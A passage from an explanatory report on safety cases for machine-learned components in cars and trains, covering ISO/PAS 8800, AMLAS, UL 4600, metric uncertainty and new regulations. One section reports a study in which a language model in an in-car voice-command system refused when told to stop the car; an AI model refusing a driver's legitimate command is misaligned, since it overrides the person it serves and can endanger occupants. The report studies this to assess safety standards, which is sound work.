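The requirements are precise, but whether they are adequate depends on the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a false detection rate of 1% per frame would mean a false detection roughly every three seconds, which is tolerable only if the car's decision software waits for several consistent frames before acting. A bigger problem is that a detector can meet the 95% requirement without ever recognising one sign in twenty, perhaps because those signs are faded, and the car will drive past them. If the detector instead missed every sign in a random 5% of frames, it would also meet the requirement, but the car would still stop at every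 sign. The argument therefore needs evidence on how misses cluster.

The developer then translates the three requirements into a form suited to training and testing. Hawkins uses mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the real signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well its boxes fit the signs. Box fit is the area of overlap between the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover. The detector must achieve an mAP of at least 0.90 in all listed conditions of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

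An mAP of 0.90 doesn't by itself show that a detector meets the requirements of 95% of frames and 1.2 metres. A detector can miss more signs and keep the same score if it also reports fewer false ones. The developer must therefore justify the threshold separately, for example by calculating distances from the images and showing that a box too far from the sign's true position would also fail the overlap test. A standard that only required "mAP of at least 0.90" would not require this justification.

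### Specifying the data

ISO 26262 has no counterpart to the next stage, because conventional programmers don't write software by collecting pictures. Hawkins sets requirements under four headings:

- **Relevance:** the images resemble those from the car's own camera and show only signs used on British roads.
- **Accuracy:** each labelled box contains the whole sign, even where something hides part of it.
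- **Balance:** every type of sign has the same number of samples.
- **Completeness:** the samples cover every viable combination of the listed conditions.

The example dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, all from Germany. The developers removed signs that Britain doesn't use. They merged several rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs. The dataset had too few images of heavy rain, so they generated more with AI and checked random samples of the results.

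Setting this out in an argument lets a reviewer see the weak points. Removing German signs doesn't supply British signs that Germany lacks, and merging the wildlife warnings balances the classes only by redefining them. The completeness requirement is also demanding. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and light, obscuration and damage have three each, which makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. One image of every combination for all 43 types would take 74,304 images, more than the whole dataset. Some combinations may not be viable, but the developer has to say which ones and why.

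### Safety analysis and verification

Safety analysis means looking for ways the AI could cause harm and turning each one into a requirement or a safeguard. The stop-sign example only mentions this step, but Abbaspour and colleagues work through it for their motorway detector. If the detector failed to notice that the car was leaving the motorway, the car would continue in conditions it was not designed for. They therefore require the detector to calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If that confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds.

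Abbaspour and colleagues present their numbers as a proof of concept, and two of them show why such numbers need checking. They require at least 99% of classifications to be correct and no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, the system makes 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 errors. The two figures are compatible only if a "false classification" means an error lasting longer than one reading, which the requirement doesn't specify. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves such numbers to the developer, so it would not resolve this.

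For the sign detector, the developers adapted a network from a self-driving truck, trained many candidates and discarded those that failed the mAP requirement. They chose the remaining candidate with the best compromise between missed signs and false detections, and recorded their reasons in a log.

People who had no part in development then assembled a separate verification dataset that included extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. The testers also increased artificial haze in steps to find where the detector would fail. The detector kept an mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Someone must relate that level to real fog to judge whether the detector meets the aim of coping with fog at least as well as a competent human driver. If it doesn't, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developer to report the limit to the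 engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. Hawkins suggests they might then restrict the car to lighter fog.

### AMLAS as a pattern for the argument

All this produces a pile of documents, and the developer still has to turn them into an argument. AMLAS, guidance on the assurance of machine learning in autonomous systems, offers a pattern for doing so. The University of York released it in 2021 with Hawkins as first author, and the stop-sign example follows much the same order. AMLAS divides the work into six stages: scoping, machine learning requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. For each stage it lists the activities and the documents they should produce, and provides a template argument with blanks for the particular system. Filled in for the stop-sign detector, the templates give roughly this:

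- Claim: the detector meets its three safety requirements within the operational design domain.
  - Claim: an mAP of 0.90 in the listed conditions is enough to meet them.
    - Evidence: the analysis that relates mAP to missed frames and metres.
  - Claim: the data are suitable.
    - Evidence: the results of checking the data requirements.
  - Claim: the developers chose and trained the model appropriately.
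    - Evidence: the development log.
  - Claim: the chosen model achieves the required mAP.
    - Evidence: the independent tests, including the haze test.
  - Claim: the detector still performs as required once it is installed in the vehicle.
    - Evidence: tests of the integrated system.

The stop-sign example ends before the last claim. A carmaker could use the finished argument as one branch of a safety case for the whole vehicle, such as the one UL 4600 requires.

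The template makes it harder to forget a claim, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. The Civil Aviation Authority could award points for evidence about a modem, whereas AMLAS has no such scale for a detector. The example argument in ISO/PAS 8800 partly addresses this problem with "assurance claim points", which mark where the author has to explain why a reader should trust an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. A 2024 ISO draft gave an example of each.

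### How 99.5% can miss a target of 98%

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, point out that it is often unclear how a metric relates to a safety requirement and how much confidence the result deserves. Suppose a detector must have a recall of at least 98%, meaning that it finds at least 98% of real objects. It passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%, which would be sufficient under a simple pass mark.

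But the 99.5% is only as reliable as the test data. Of 1,000 labels checked, 997 were correct, so some of the "passes" may be wrong. The test images also have to represent the conditions the car will meet, and the developer has only the supplier's assertion that they do.

For doubts of this kind, Burton, Herd and Zacchi use subjective logic, a way of calculating with uncertain evidence. It expresses confidence in a claim as three numbers that add up to 1: belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u). For r successes and s failures,

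b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 acts as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so uncertainty starts at 1 and shrinks as evidence accumulates. The uncertainty u is 0.00005 for the 40,000 tests and 0.002, about forty times as large, for the 1,000 labels. The supplier's assertion has no successes or failures to count, so someone has to decide how much uncertainty to assign it.

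A rough calculation indicates how much depends on that decision. With a 99.5% pass rate in 40,000 tests, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 99.43%. Three wrong labels in 1,000 are compatible with a true label error rate of up to about 0.9%. Even if every wrong label hid a missed object, recall would still be about 98.5%, so the counted evidence supports the target with about half a percentage point to spare. But if one object in twenty on real roads is of a kind missing from the images, and the detector finds only 85% of those, recall could be as low as 97.8%, below the target. Running another 40,000 tests on the same supplier's images would therefore hardly help, and the developer should spend the money on checking where the images came from or on collecting new ones. A pass mark would not have revealed this problem because it applies only to the test result. The zero-failure calculation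 for mileage has a similar limitation, since it also assumes representative conditions.

The 97.8% is only as reliable as the two guesses behind it, and an analyst who trusts the supplier more could choose different guesses that give a pass. Writing the argument down lets reviewers see and challenge these guesses.

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, argue that single figures such as recall give only a partial and indirect view of the safety risk. In Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety*, a blog post about that paper, a measured recall of 98% drops to a cautious estimate of 96% after allowing for measurement uncertainty, and to about 95% when the analysis includes the model's calibration, which is how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*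 (2026) applies the formulas to a detector that found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones. The count alone gives an uncertainty of only 0.0008, so the researchers added more by hand to reflect how little they knew about the dataset's quality.

### Monitoring in the field

The argument can become wrong after the car goes on sale, for example if a city introduces a new kind of temporary stop sign. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore has a clause on operation, which covers collecting field data, evaluating the risk, choosing countermeasures and periodically re-evaluating the argument. For the sign detector, a carmaker could compare detections with a map of known stop signs and investigate places where cars repeatedly detect no sign. The carmaker could also use this data to test the assumption that the original images were representative.

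Abbaspour and colleagues describe how developers could use the results to revise the requirements. They start with a target for the vehicle, such as at most one undesired event per million kilometres. If the observed risk is higher, the developer tightens the requirements, perhaps by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, and tests again. Each modified system needs new approval before release, and after retraining the developer must also argue which of the old evidence still applies.

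### Who breaks down the target for the vehicle?

Werling and colleagues describe the safety work behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. They object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken down the vehicle's risk acceptance criterion (the rule for deciding whether its remaining risk is tolerable) into error rates for the AI component. ISO 21448 recommends such a breakdown but is vague about how to do it.

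The gap matters less when the driver is attentive. A lane-keeping system might be allowed one failure every 1,000 hours because the driver can usually correct it, and engineers can test for that rate on the road. If the driver isn't watching the road, the car needs a far lower failure rate, and testing the whole vehicle on the road would take impractically long.

BMW's approach is to measure the parts and calculate the risk of the whole. In a simplified example from the paper, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians, which gives estimated failure probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

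p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

Testing the complete car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times as many encounters. The smaller number is enough only if the sensors fail independently. If one encounter in 10,000 happened in fog that blinded two sensors at once, the failure probability would be about ten times higher. The full framework therefore includes a separate analysis of how the sensors' failures depend on each other.

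In defence of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO explicitly puts hazard and risk analysis outside the document's scope and assigns it to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and more specific standards. This division is reasonable in principle, but it works only if those standards explain how to do the breakdown. The stop-sign example supports the BMW criticism. It refers to a permitted number of misses per 1,000 miles without stating the number, then arrives at 95% of frames without showing the calculation, so a developer could build a careful argument on an unjustified target.

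### Language models in cars

A second criticism concerns systems that use large language models to turn a driver's spoken request into an instruction for the car. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, find the measures suggested in ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete for this purpose. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on "value alignment", meaning that the AI behaves in line with human values and with what people intend the system to do. It suggests adversarial testing, an ethical framework, specifying values, reward modelling and robustness testing.

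Carmakers can't easily apply these to a model they buy from an AI company. Reward modelling, in which developers train a model on judgements of its answers, is expensive and normally happens before the carmaker receives the model. Specifying values may mean writing instructions in plain language, which nobody has shown to be reliable enough for a safety-critical vehicle function. The data requirements are also hard to meet because a carmaker can hardly trace a closed model's training data to a car's safety requirements.

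Feakins and colleagues tested four models in Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes speech, passes it to a language model and runs the commands it writes. They gave each model 30 spoken commands covering motorways, junctions and parking. One model refused when told to stop. Some answers arrived in under 0.1 seconds, but some of the models that do better on other tasks took many seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second. The researchers wanted to show that such failures occur, not to estimate how often. Newer models may well be faster or refuse less, but a faster model doesn't give the carmaker any more control over its training.

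The paper presents its findings as a safety argument with several unfinished branches. This partly counts in favour of ISO/PAS 8800, since a developer who can't complete the argument has a good reason not to let the model control a car. But a less careful developer could fill in the same branches with a system prompt and a few tests, and ISO/PAS 8800 sets no minimum requirement that would rule this out.

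### The planned full standard

ISO lists the 2024 document as due for revision, and a full International Standard in several parts is at an early stage. In March 2026, the committee abandoned a proposal for another publicly available specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. It registered two new projects on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can add more detailed requirements for specific methods such as machine learning.

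Work on two supporting reports began in June 2026. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a project page from the German standards body, describes a report on worked examples, and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* describes one on metrics. The metrics report could help developers choose and justify thresholds like the 0.90 for stop signs. Until it is published, they have to defend such numbers case by case.

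## How does UL 4600 combine a free-form argument with required topics?

An argument about a road-sign detector covers one component, but developers also have to argue that the whole vehicle is safe, including its brakes, its maintenance and its behaviour when a sensor fails. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, lets developers design the vehicle however they like, but their argument, or safety case, must address a long list of topics that the standard supplies. Philip Koopman, who led the technical work, said "We're standardizing the safety case" in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

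UL 4600 grew out of an industry event in April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Underwriters Laboratories (2020), a non-profit standards body, announced the first edition on 1 April 2020. A second edition followed in March 2022. The third edition added trucks in March 2023 (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). It was still the latest in June 2026.

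According to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the safety case must include any infrastructure, services and support processes that affect safety. If a truck depends on depot staff to clean its cameras, the argument must cover that cleaning. But the standard does not cover how well human drivers stay alert, so it is of limited help with a car whose owner has to take over when the system cannot continue.

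### Prompts and their grades

Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement and then lists "prompt elements", which are hazards, pitfalls and practices for the developer to consider. Koopman describes them as "Did you think of that?" questions. Examples include lightning striking a moving vehicle and a strip of black tyre tread on fresh black asphalt. The first edition ran to 281 pages, mostly because of these lists.

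Every prompt has one of four grades, which determines how freely a developer may set it aside.

| Grade | May the developer leave it out? |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | No |
| Required | Only if it does not fit the vehicle, and with a written reason |
| Highly recommended | Yes, with a written reason |
| Recommended | Yes |

A developer whose vehicle uses no machine learning can skip the required prompts on training data by recording that fact. The written reason gives a reviewer something specific to challenge. In contrast, if a developer forgot about tyre debris, an ordinary safety case would not show the omission.

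British air traffic companies accepted SW01's objectives but did not know how to meet them. The prompts in UL 4600 address this problem by giving developers somewhere to start without dictating the answers. They also tempt developers to write a paragraph under each prompt and stop. UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects design teams to add hazards particular to their own vehicle and operational design domain. An assessor can easily check that a team has answered the prompts, but has to know the technology well to notice a hazard missing from both the standard and the team's argument.

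Underwriters Laboratories says that the standard "prescribes topics that must be addressed", so UL 4600 dictates what the safety argument must cover but leaves the engineering open. It permits but does not require conformity with other standards such as ISO 26262. In practice, engineers combine several standards. For example, *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) uses UL 4600 with a newer ISO document on automated driving. One requirement in UL 4600 does come close to specifying how the vehicle must behave. Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) lists it as new in the second edition, and it requires that an occupant be able to get out safely on demand and unconditionally.

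### Answering the tyre-tread prompt

According to UL Standards & Engagement, which now publishes UL 4600, an answer to such a question should explain how perception, braking, steering and fallback behaviour respond, what timing the developer assumes, what evidence supports the response, and what residual risk remains. The tyre tread, for example, is hard for a perception system to detect because black rubber contrasts little with black asphalt in a camera image and reflects little of the laser light that lidar relies on.

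Suppose a driverless truck travels at 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second. It takes half a second to react and then slows by 4 metres per second every second. (These figures and the test results below are invented.) The distance it needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a = 25 × 0.5 + 25²/(2 × 4) ≈ 91 metres

The developer could then write:

- Claim: the truck stops before it reaches a tyre tread lying in its lane.
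  - Argument: it needs 91 metres to stop from 90 km/h, so it will stop in time if it detects the tread at least that far away and brakes as assumed.
    - Evidence: in 300 test runs on new asphalt, by day and by night, it always detected the tread from more than 91 metres.
    - Evidence: in brake tests, a fully loaded truck slowed at the assumed rate.
  - Residual risk: with no late detection in 300 runs, the true rate of late detection is below 1%, with 95% confidence. If a truck meets a tread in its lane once every 50,000 km, that is at most one late detection per 5 million km.

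A reviewer can now look for weak points. If the brake tests took place on a dry road and the truck slows by only 3 metres per second every second in the rain, it needs 117 metres to stop, so detecting a tread at 91 metres is too late. The developer would have to show that the truck can detect treads from further away, or slow it to about 78 km/h when the road is wet. The 1% figure also depends on the test treads resembling those on real roads. A tread that has turned grey after a month in the sun may be easier to see, while one flattened by traffic may be harder to see.

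UL Standards & Engagement expects the safety case for a fleet to address thousands of questions like this one. Much of that work can go out of date when the developer retrains the perception network. Koopman answers complaints about the length by saying that developers "only have to do the stuff that matters", but they first have to go through the whole list to find out which items matter.

### Indicators that can prove the argument wrong

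UL 4600 also requires a plan for monitoring the safety case once vehicles are in service. The plan uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) distinguishes these indicators from evidence, although both may use the same kind of data. Developers generally collect evidence before an assessment to support a claim, whereas an indicator detects situations in which the claim might be false.

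Lagging indicators measure harm or near-harm directly, through crashes, near misses and traffic violations. Leading indicators measure things that may predict harm, such as sensor malfunctions or how often perception fails. A developer can start collecting leading indicators in simulation, long before the fleet has driven far enough for its crash rate to be informative. Wagner and Carlan add that the developer has to keep comparing the predictions with what happens, since a leading indicator is useful only if it predicts harm.

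For the tyre tread, the developer could measure how often trucks in service first detect a tread from less than 91 metres away, and set a threshold of 1%. Suppose the fleet encounters 200 treads and detects eight of them late. If the true rate were 1%, we would expect two late detections, and the chance of eight or more would be about one in 1,000. Regardless of the results of the 300 test runs, the developer should conclude that the claim is false on real roads.

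This indicator misses any tread that the truck never detects, because that tread does not appear in the perception log. The developer needs a second source, such as jolts that the suspension records, to find those cases. An indicator that relies on the same network as the claim can stay low even while the network fails.

According to Wagner and Carlan, a violation should trigger remediation, and the operator may have to ground the fleet while engineers find the cause and correct the vehicle or the argument. At launch, all the indicators should be within their thresholds, but confidence in them is still low because data is scarce. The safety case at launch is therefore partly a prediction, which the public will help to test.

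### What the standard leaves open

According to Underwriters Laboratories, UL 4600 sets no performance criteria, no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. It also has no requirements on the ethics of releasing a product, and it requires a cybersecurity plan but treats the details as out of scope. The truck's developer must work out the figure of one late detection per 5 million km but cannot tell from the standard whether it is low enough.

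The standard does not cover road tests of prototypes either. It would not have applied to the Uber car that crashed in Tempe before the project began, because that car was a prototype with a human safety driver on board.

It is defensible for UL 4600 not to set an acceptable level of risk, since a committee of engineers and insurers has no special authority to decide how many deaths a city should tolerate. But under a voluntary standard, the company that wants to sell the vehicle will usually decide. Wagner and Carlan try to limit this freedom in their template for safety cases that conform to UL 4600. They require risk acceptance criteria to follow industry practice, regulation and the expectations of society, and they draw on guidance from a German ethics commission. They also say that a company should not start with a low safety target on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs,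 or use the immaturity of safe machine learning as a reason to neglect well-known practices elsewhere in the vehicle.

Because of the mileage problem, a developer cannot prove before launch that a vehicle is safer than human drivers. Wagner and Carlan instead propose a "positive trust balance", in which the developer argues from validation, engineering rigour, feedback after launch and safety culture that it can expect the risk to be low, and keeps checking that expectation. This is more honest than claiming proof, but it makes the decision to launch depend heavily on safety culture, which is much harder to measure than stopping distance. Both worked at Edge Case Research, which helped to develop UL 4600 and advises companies on applying it, so they have a commercial interest in the approach.

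### Two assessments and a short report

UL 4600 requires a self-assessment and an independent assessment. Koopman explains how they differ in Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide from 2021. In the self-assessment, experts from the development team judge the technical substance of the safety case. The independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable.

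So the people who know enough to question the 300 test runs may be colleagues of those who did them. The independent assessor would check that the tyre-tread claim exists and links to a test report, but might not question whether the asphalt on the test track was dark enough. The assessor may also work for the same company, though Koopman encourages developers to bring in an outside firm.

The resulting report describes how far the developer has conformed to the requirements of UL 4600. It does not reveal what is in the safety case, and the developer does not have to show the technical contents to the public or any third party. The company does not earn a special certificate. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that when the assessor signs off, only the people in the room know about it.

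This secrecy makes it easier for a company to write down its doubts, since competitors and lawyers will not read them. But it also means that an outsider who learns that a truck conforms to UL 4600 knows that someone has reviewed an argument for its safety, but not what level of risk the argument accepts or how good the evidence is.

### Uber's framework as a comparison

In July 2019, nine months before UL 4600 appeared, Uber's self-driving division, Uber ATG, made part of its argument public by releasing a safety case framework that other companies could reuse. According to Nat Beuse, Uber ATG's head of safety, the top-level claim was that its vehicles were "sufficiently safe to be on public roads". Uber ATG also had a seat on the panel that approved UL 4600, so we expect the two documents to overlap.

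A reviewer can measure the overlap by counting how many of UL 4600's clauses have a matching goal in Uber's framework. The resulting ratio shows how much of the subject the framework covers, and a missing goal is a useful warning. A match is much less informative, because a goal about reliable sensing matches the clauses on sensors even if nobody has tested the sensors with a muddy lens.

The computer scientist Martyn Thomas made a similar objection within a week of the release. In *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, Thomas (2019) complained that Uber had so far published only the goals. He wanted to see one of the hardest, such as cybersecurity, worked out in enough detail to show how Uber would achieve it and why the assurance would be sufficient. He also found no answer to "how safe is safe enough?" UL 4600 goes further than a list of goals because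 it requires evidence, an assessor and a monitoring plan, but it also leaves that question unanswered.

### A US bill for trucks

Several legislators have started to answer that question. In the United States, the BUILD America 250 Act would require manufacturers of automated commercial vehicles to have a safety case. It covers heavy trucks, large passenger vehicles and vehicles carrying hazardous materials if they have automation of Level 3 or higher on SAE International's scale. A Level 3 vehicle drives itself but needs a person to take over on request, while Levels 4 and 5 don't require that person. The bill does not cover most robotaxis and private cars.

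The bill is not law. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the House transportation committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026. The full House had not voted on it by 6 November, and Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote unlikely before the new Congress begins in January. Davis belongs to a group that opposes the bill, but the likely next chairman of the committee wants to use this bill as the starting point for a new one.

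The bill would require the Department of Transportation to write a "performance-based safety standard" within two years. According to *The BUILD America 250 Act*, by the law firm Sidley, ordinary American vehicle rules set objective tests, whereas this standard would have the manufacturer certify its own vehicle using claims, arguments and evidence that it is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The safety case would also have to describe the main hardware and software, the operational design domain, the engineering methods and a cybersecurity plan. The comparison with a human driver would supply the risk acceptance criterion that UL 4600 lacks, but not specify how much evidence is needed to meet it. Sidley notes that it is unclear how regulators would judge whether a manufacturer's case is adequate.

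Around this goal, the bill places rules of the traditional kind:

- A human operator must be on board any vehicle that mainly carries children or that carries hazardous materials requiring warning placards.
- A Level 3 vehicle must have a qualified driver in the driver's seat.
- Remote drivers, remote assistants and dispatchers must be in the United States, and remote drivers need a commercial licence.
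- Time that a remote or fallback driver spends monitoring a vehicle counts towards the legal limit on driving hours.
- Companies must report crashes, largely as a federal order already requires.

Sidley points out a tension between the first of these rules and the safety case. If a manufacturer can show that its bus is at least as safe as one with a human driver, a ban on running it without staff may keep a safer bus off the road. This argument depends on the safety case being right, and legislators have reason to doubt that it always will be. A staff member can also evacuate the children after a crash, and the rule is easy to enforce because a police officer can see whether a staff member is on board.

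An older prescriptive rule requires someone to place warning devices on the road when a truck stops on a highway, which is impossible if nobody is aboard. Another provision of the bill would allow flashing beacons on the cab instead. The rules would still specify which devices are allowed, so using a third kind would require another rule change.

For other automated vehicles, the federal road safety regulator is revising guidance that remains voluntary. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

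### The UN regulations

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved two parallel texts on automated driving. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security software company AUTOCRYPT, explains how they differ. UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 takes effect when a country writes it into national law, and that country may let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 uses type approval, in which a government authority approves a model before sale and the other participating countries recognise the approval.

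Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent member countries a notice on 30 July giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or chosen to delay.

Both texts cover Level 3 and above. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says manufacturers must use a safety case to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. If the American bill means an average driver, its benchmark is less demanding, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the other main duties: an audited safety management system, credible test environments, monitoring and reporting after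 launch, and a device that stores driving data.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the drafting papers (2026) also describes a European Commission proposal for guidance on testing how well a system hands control back to a person. The proposal removes references to the number of test users and to statistical methods for choosing that number, and instead encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios.

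Authorities can run confirmatory tests of the manufacturer's claims. Another proposal would let the assessor choose test scenarios based on the claims in the safety case, including scenarios at or beyond the edge of the operational design domain. An assessor who doubted the tyre-tread claim could then test it by laying a tread on a wet track. Neither the independent audit under UL 4600 nor self-certification under the American bill guarantees such a test.

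The most prescriptive parts concern people and records. For some systems, the vehicle must check that the person about to take over has looked at the relevant area, which proposed guidance divides into mirrors, side windows, windscreen and instruments. Engineers know reasonably well where a driver needs to look, so a specific rule is easier to justify for this than for the internal workings of a neural network. The safety case provisions are less settled, and the drafting group has already listed them for amendment or improvement. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the latest date for final proposals.

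### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The government must design these principles to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer overall. The second aim could matter even if every vehicle meets the first, because cheap driverless travel might put many more vehicles on the road.

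A vehicle qualifies only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and a named company must take responsibility for how it drives. The Act leaves most of the detailed authorisation requirements to regulations, so the duty to submit a safety case depends on them. The Law Commissions, the official bodies whose review led to the Act, recommended such a duty in 2022. As of June 2025, the government planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

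The Act is more prescriptive about advertising. A business commits an offence if it markets a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether the vehicle can safely drive itself. A manufacturer cannot answer that charge with a safety case for the vehicle, because the danger comes from a driver who stops watching the road in a car that still needs a driver.

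## How does rail approval handle a machine-learned obstacle detector?

European railway engineers already write safety cases, following the standard EN 50129, while legislators have only begun to ask for such cases for driverless road vehicles. The engineers also follow a prescriptive software standard, EN 50716, and an EU regulation, the common safety method, which sets out how to decide whether a risk is acceptable. A driverless regional train is a test of how well this combination works for machine learning.

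Some metros already run without drivers, but in protected surroundings. A driverless regional train would run through open country, so a machine would have to take over the driver's job of watching the track. Thomas and Conrad list typical safety goals for such a machine. It must recognise dangerous objects in the space the train needs to pass, and people who are in that space or close enough for the train's suction to pull them in. It must also avoid unjustified emergency braking, so it cannot simply stop the train whenever it is unsure.

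### What EN 50716 permits

EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2023), published by CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, replaced EN 50128 in November 2023. Its technique tables neither recommend nor discourage machine learning for software below SIL 1, and they list it as "not recommended" from SIL 1 to SIL 4.

A developer may still use a "not recommended" technique after recording the reasons in the quality assurance plan. For conventional software, EN 50716 lists approved combinations of techniques. If a developer uses one, the independent assessor must accept the choice and may only check that the developer applied it correctly. One combination for software architecture at SIL 3 and 4 consists of defensive programming, error-detecting codes, fully defined interfaces, a structured methodology and one more technique from a short list. No approved combination includes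 machine learning, so a developer who uses it has to persuade the assessor, who may reject the choice.

An annex describes four problems that CENELEC is not confident can be solved with techniques that exist or are under development. Three are incomplete training data, test coverage and confirming that the network has learned the correct function. The fourth is that small changes to an image can completely change the network's output, because the network has learned statistical correlations rather than causes.

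The annex concludes that "any form of generally-recognized good practice has yet to emerge". So a developer has to write a rationale, but EN 50716 doesn't describe a good one.

CENELEC's draft amendment, *Railway Applications* (2026), is unlikely to make an obstacle detector easier to approve. It adds guidance on machine learning and generative AI but no new technical requirements. According to EVS, the Estonian standards body, the planned guidance includes examples of AI in areas that are not critical to safety. The draft was open for comment until 26 June 2026, and CENELEC plans to publish the amendment in April 2027.

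### The common safety method

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) establishes the common safety method. Walter and Hegemann (2024), in *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance*, summarise how it works for a change that affects railway safety. The company proposing the change first defines the system, then identifies the hazards and enters them in a log. For every hazard that is more than a broadly acceptable risk, it chooses at least one of three routes:

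- **Code of practice:** apply an established set of rules that controls the hazard.
- **Reference system:** compare the new system with a similar one whose safety people already accept.
- **Explicit risk estimation:** analyse how often harm could occur and how severe it could be, and derive requirements from that.

The company must then demonstrate that the system meets the resulting safety requirements. If it discovers a new hazard while doing so, it must assess the risks again. The regulation prescribes a process but lets the company use prescriptive rules for one hazard and an argument for another.

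### Looking for a code of practice

ERA, the EU's rail agency, defines a *code of practice* as a written set of rules that can control specific hazards when applied correctly. Thomas and Conrad find no universal rules of this kind for safety-critical machine learning, in rail or any other industry. They think some existing railway rules could help, but only if combined with explicit risk estimation.

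Walter and Hegemann, of the German railway company Deutsche Bahn, reached a similar conclusion about ARGO, a robot that photographs the undersides of trains so software can look for defects. A research institute reviewed rulebooks for them from the car, medical, aviation and rail sectors. Many were still in development, and the published ones covered only parts of the problem.

The institute finished its review in 2022, before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, but that document would not have filled the gap. It leaves the detailed safety requirements to each developer, so following it does not in itself control a hazard.

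This approval route suits an industry that learns from its accidents. In *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight current and former British railway staff. Those who had worked on new lines said they followed guidelines from earlier routes, which the industry updates after incidents. That works for embankments because railways have long experience with them, but nobody has comparable experience with a neural network that detects obstacles on the track.

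### Comparing the detector with a metro or a driver

Driverless metros are a weak reference system because they run in protected surroundings. Thomas and Conrad would adopt only selected safety objectives from them. Human drivers are the obvious alternative, but estimates of their performance vary greatly.

A simple assumption is that a driver makes 10⁻³ errors per hour, or one every 1,000 hours. Even if each error left the driver inattentive for a full hour, the driver would miss only about one obstacle in 1,000, a failure rate of 0.1%. Thomas and Conrad also cite a 2024 study by Lahneche and colleagues, which found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. That implies a failure rate of 70%.

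Much of the difference comes from what the figures measure. The hourly rate counts mistakes, while the 30% also reflects collisions that an attentive driver could not have prevented. Suppose a train travels at 120 km/h, or 33 metres per second, and slows by 0.8 metres per second every second. It needs

d = v²/2a = 33.3²/(2 × 0.8) ≈ 690 metres

to stop, not counting the driver's reaction time. A driver who notices a person 400 metres ahead has made no mistake but will still hit them.

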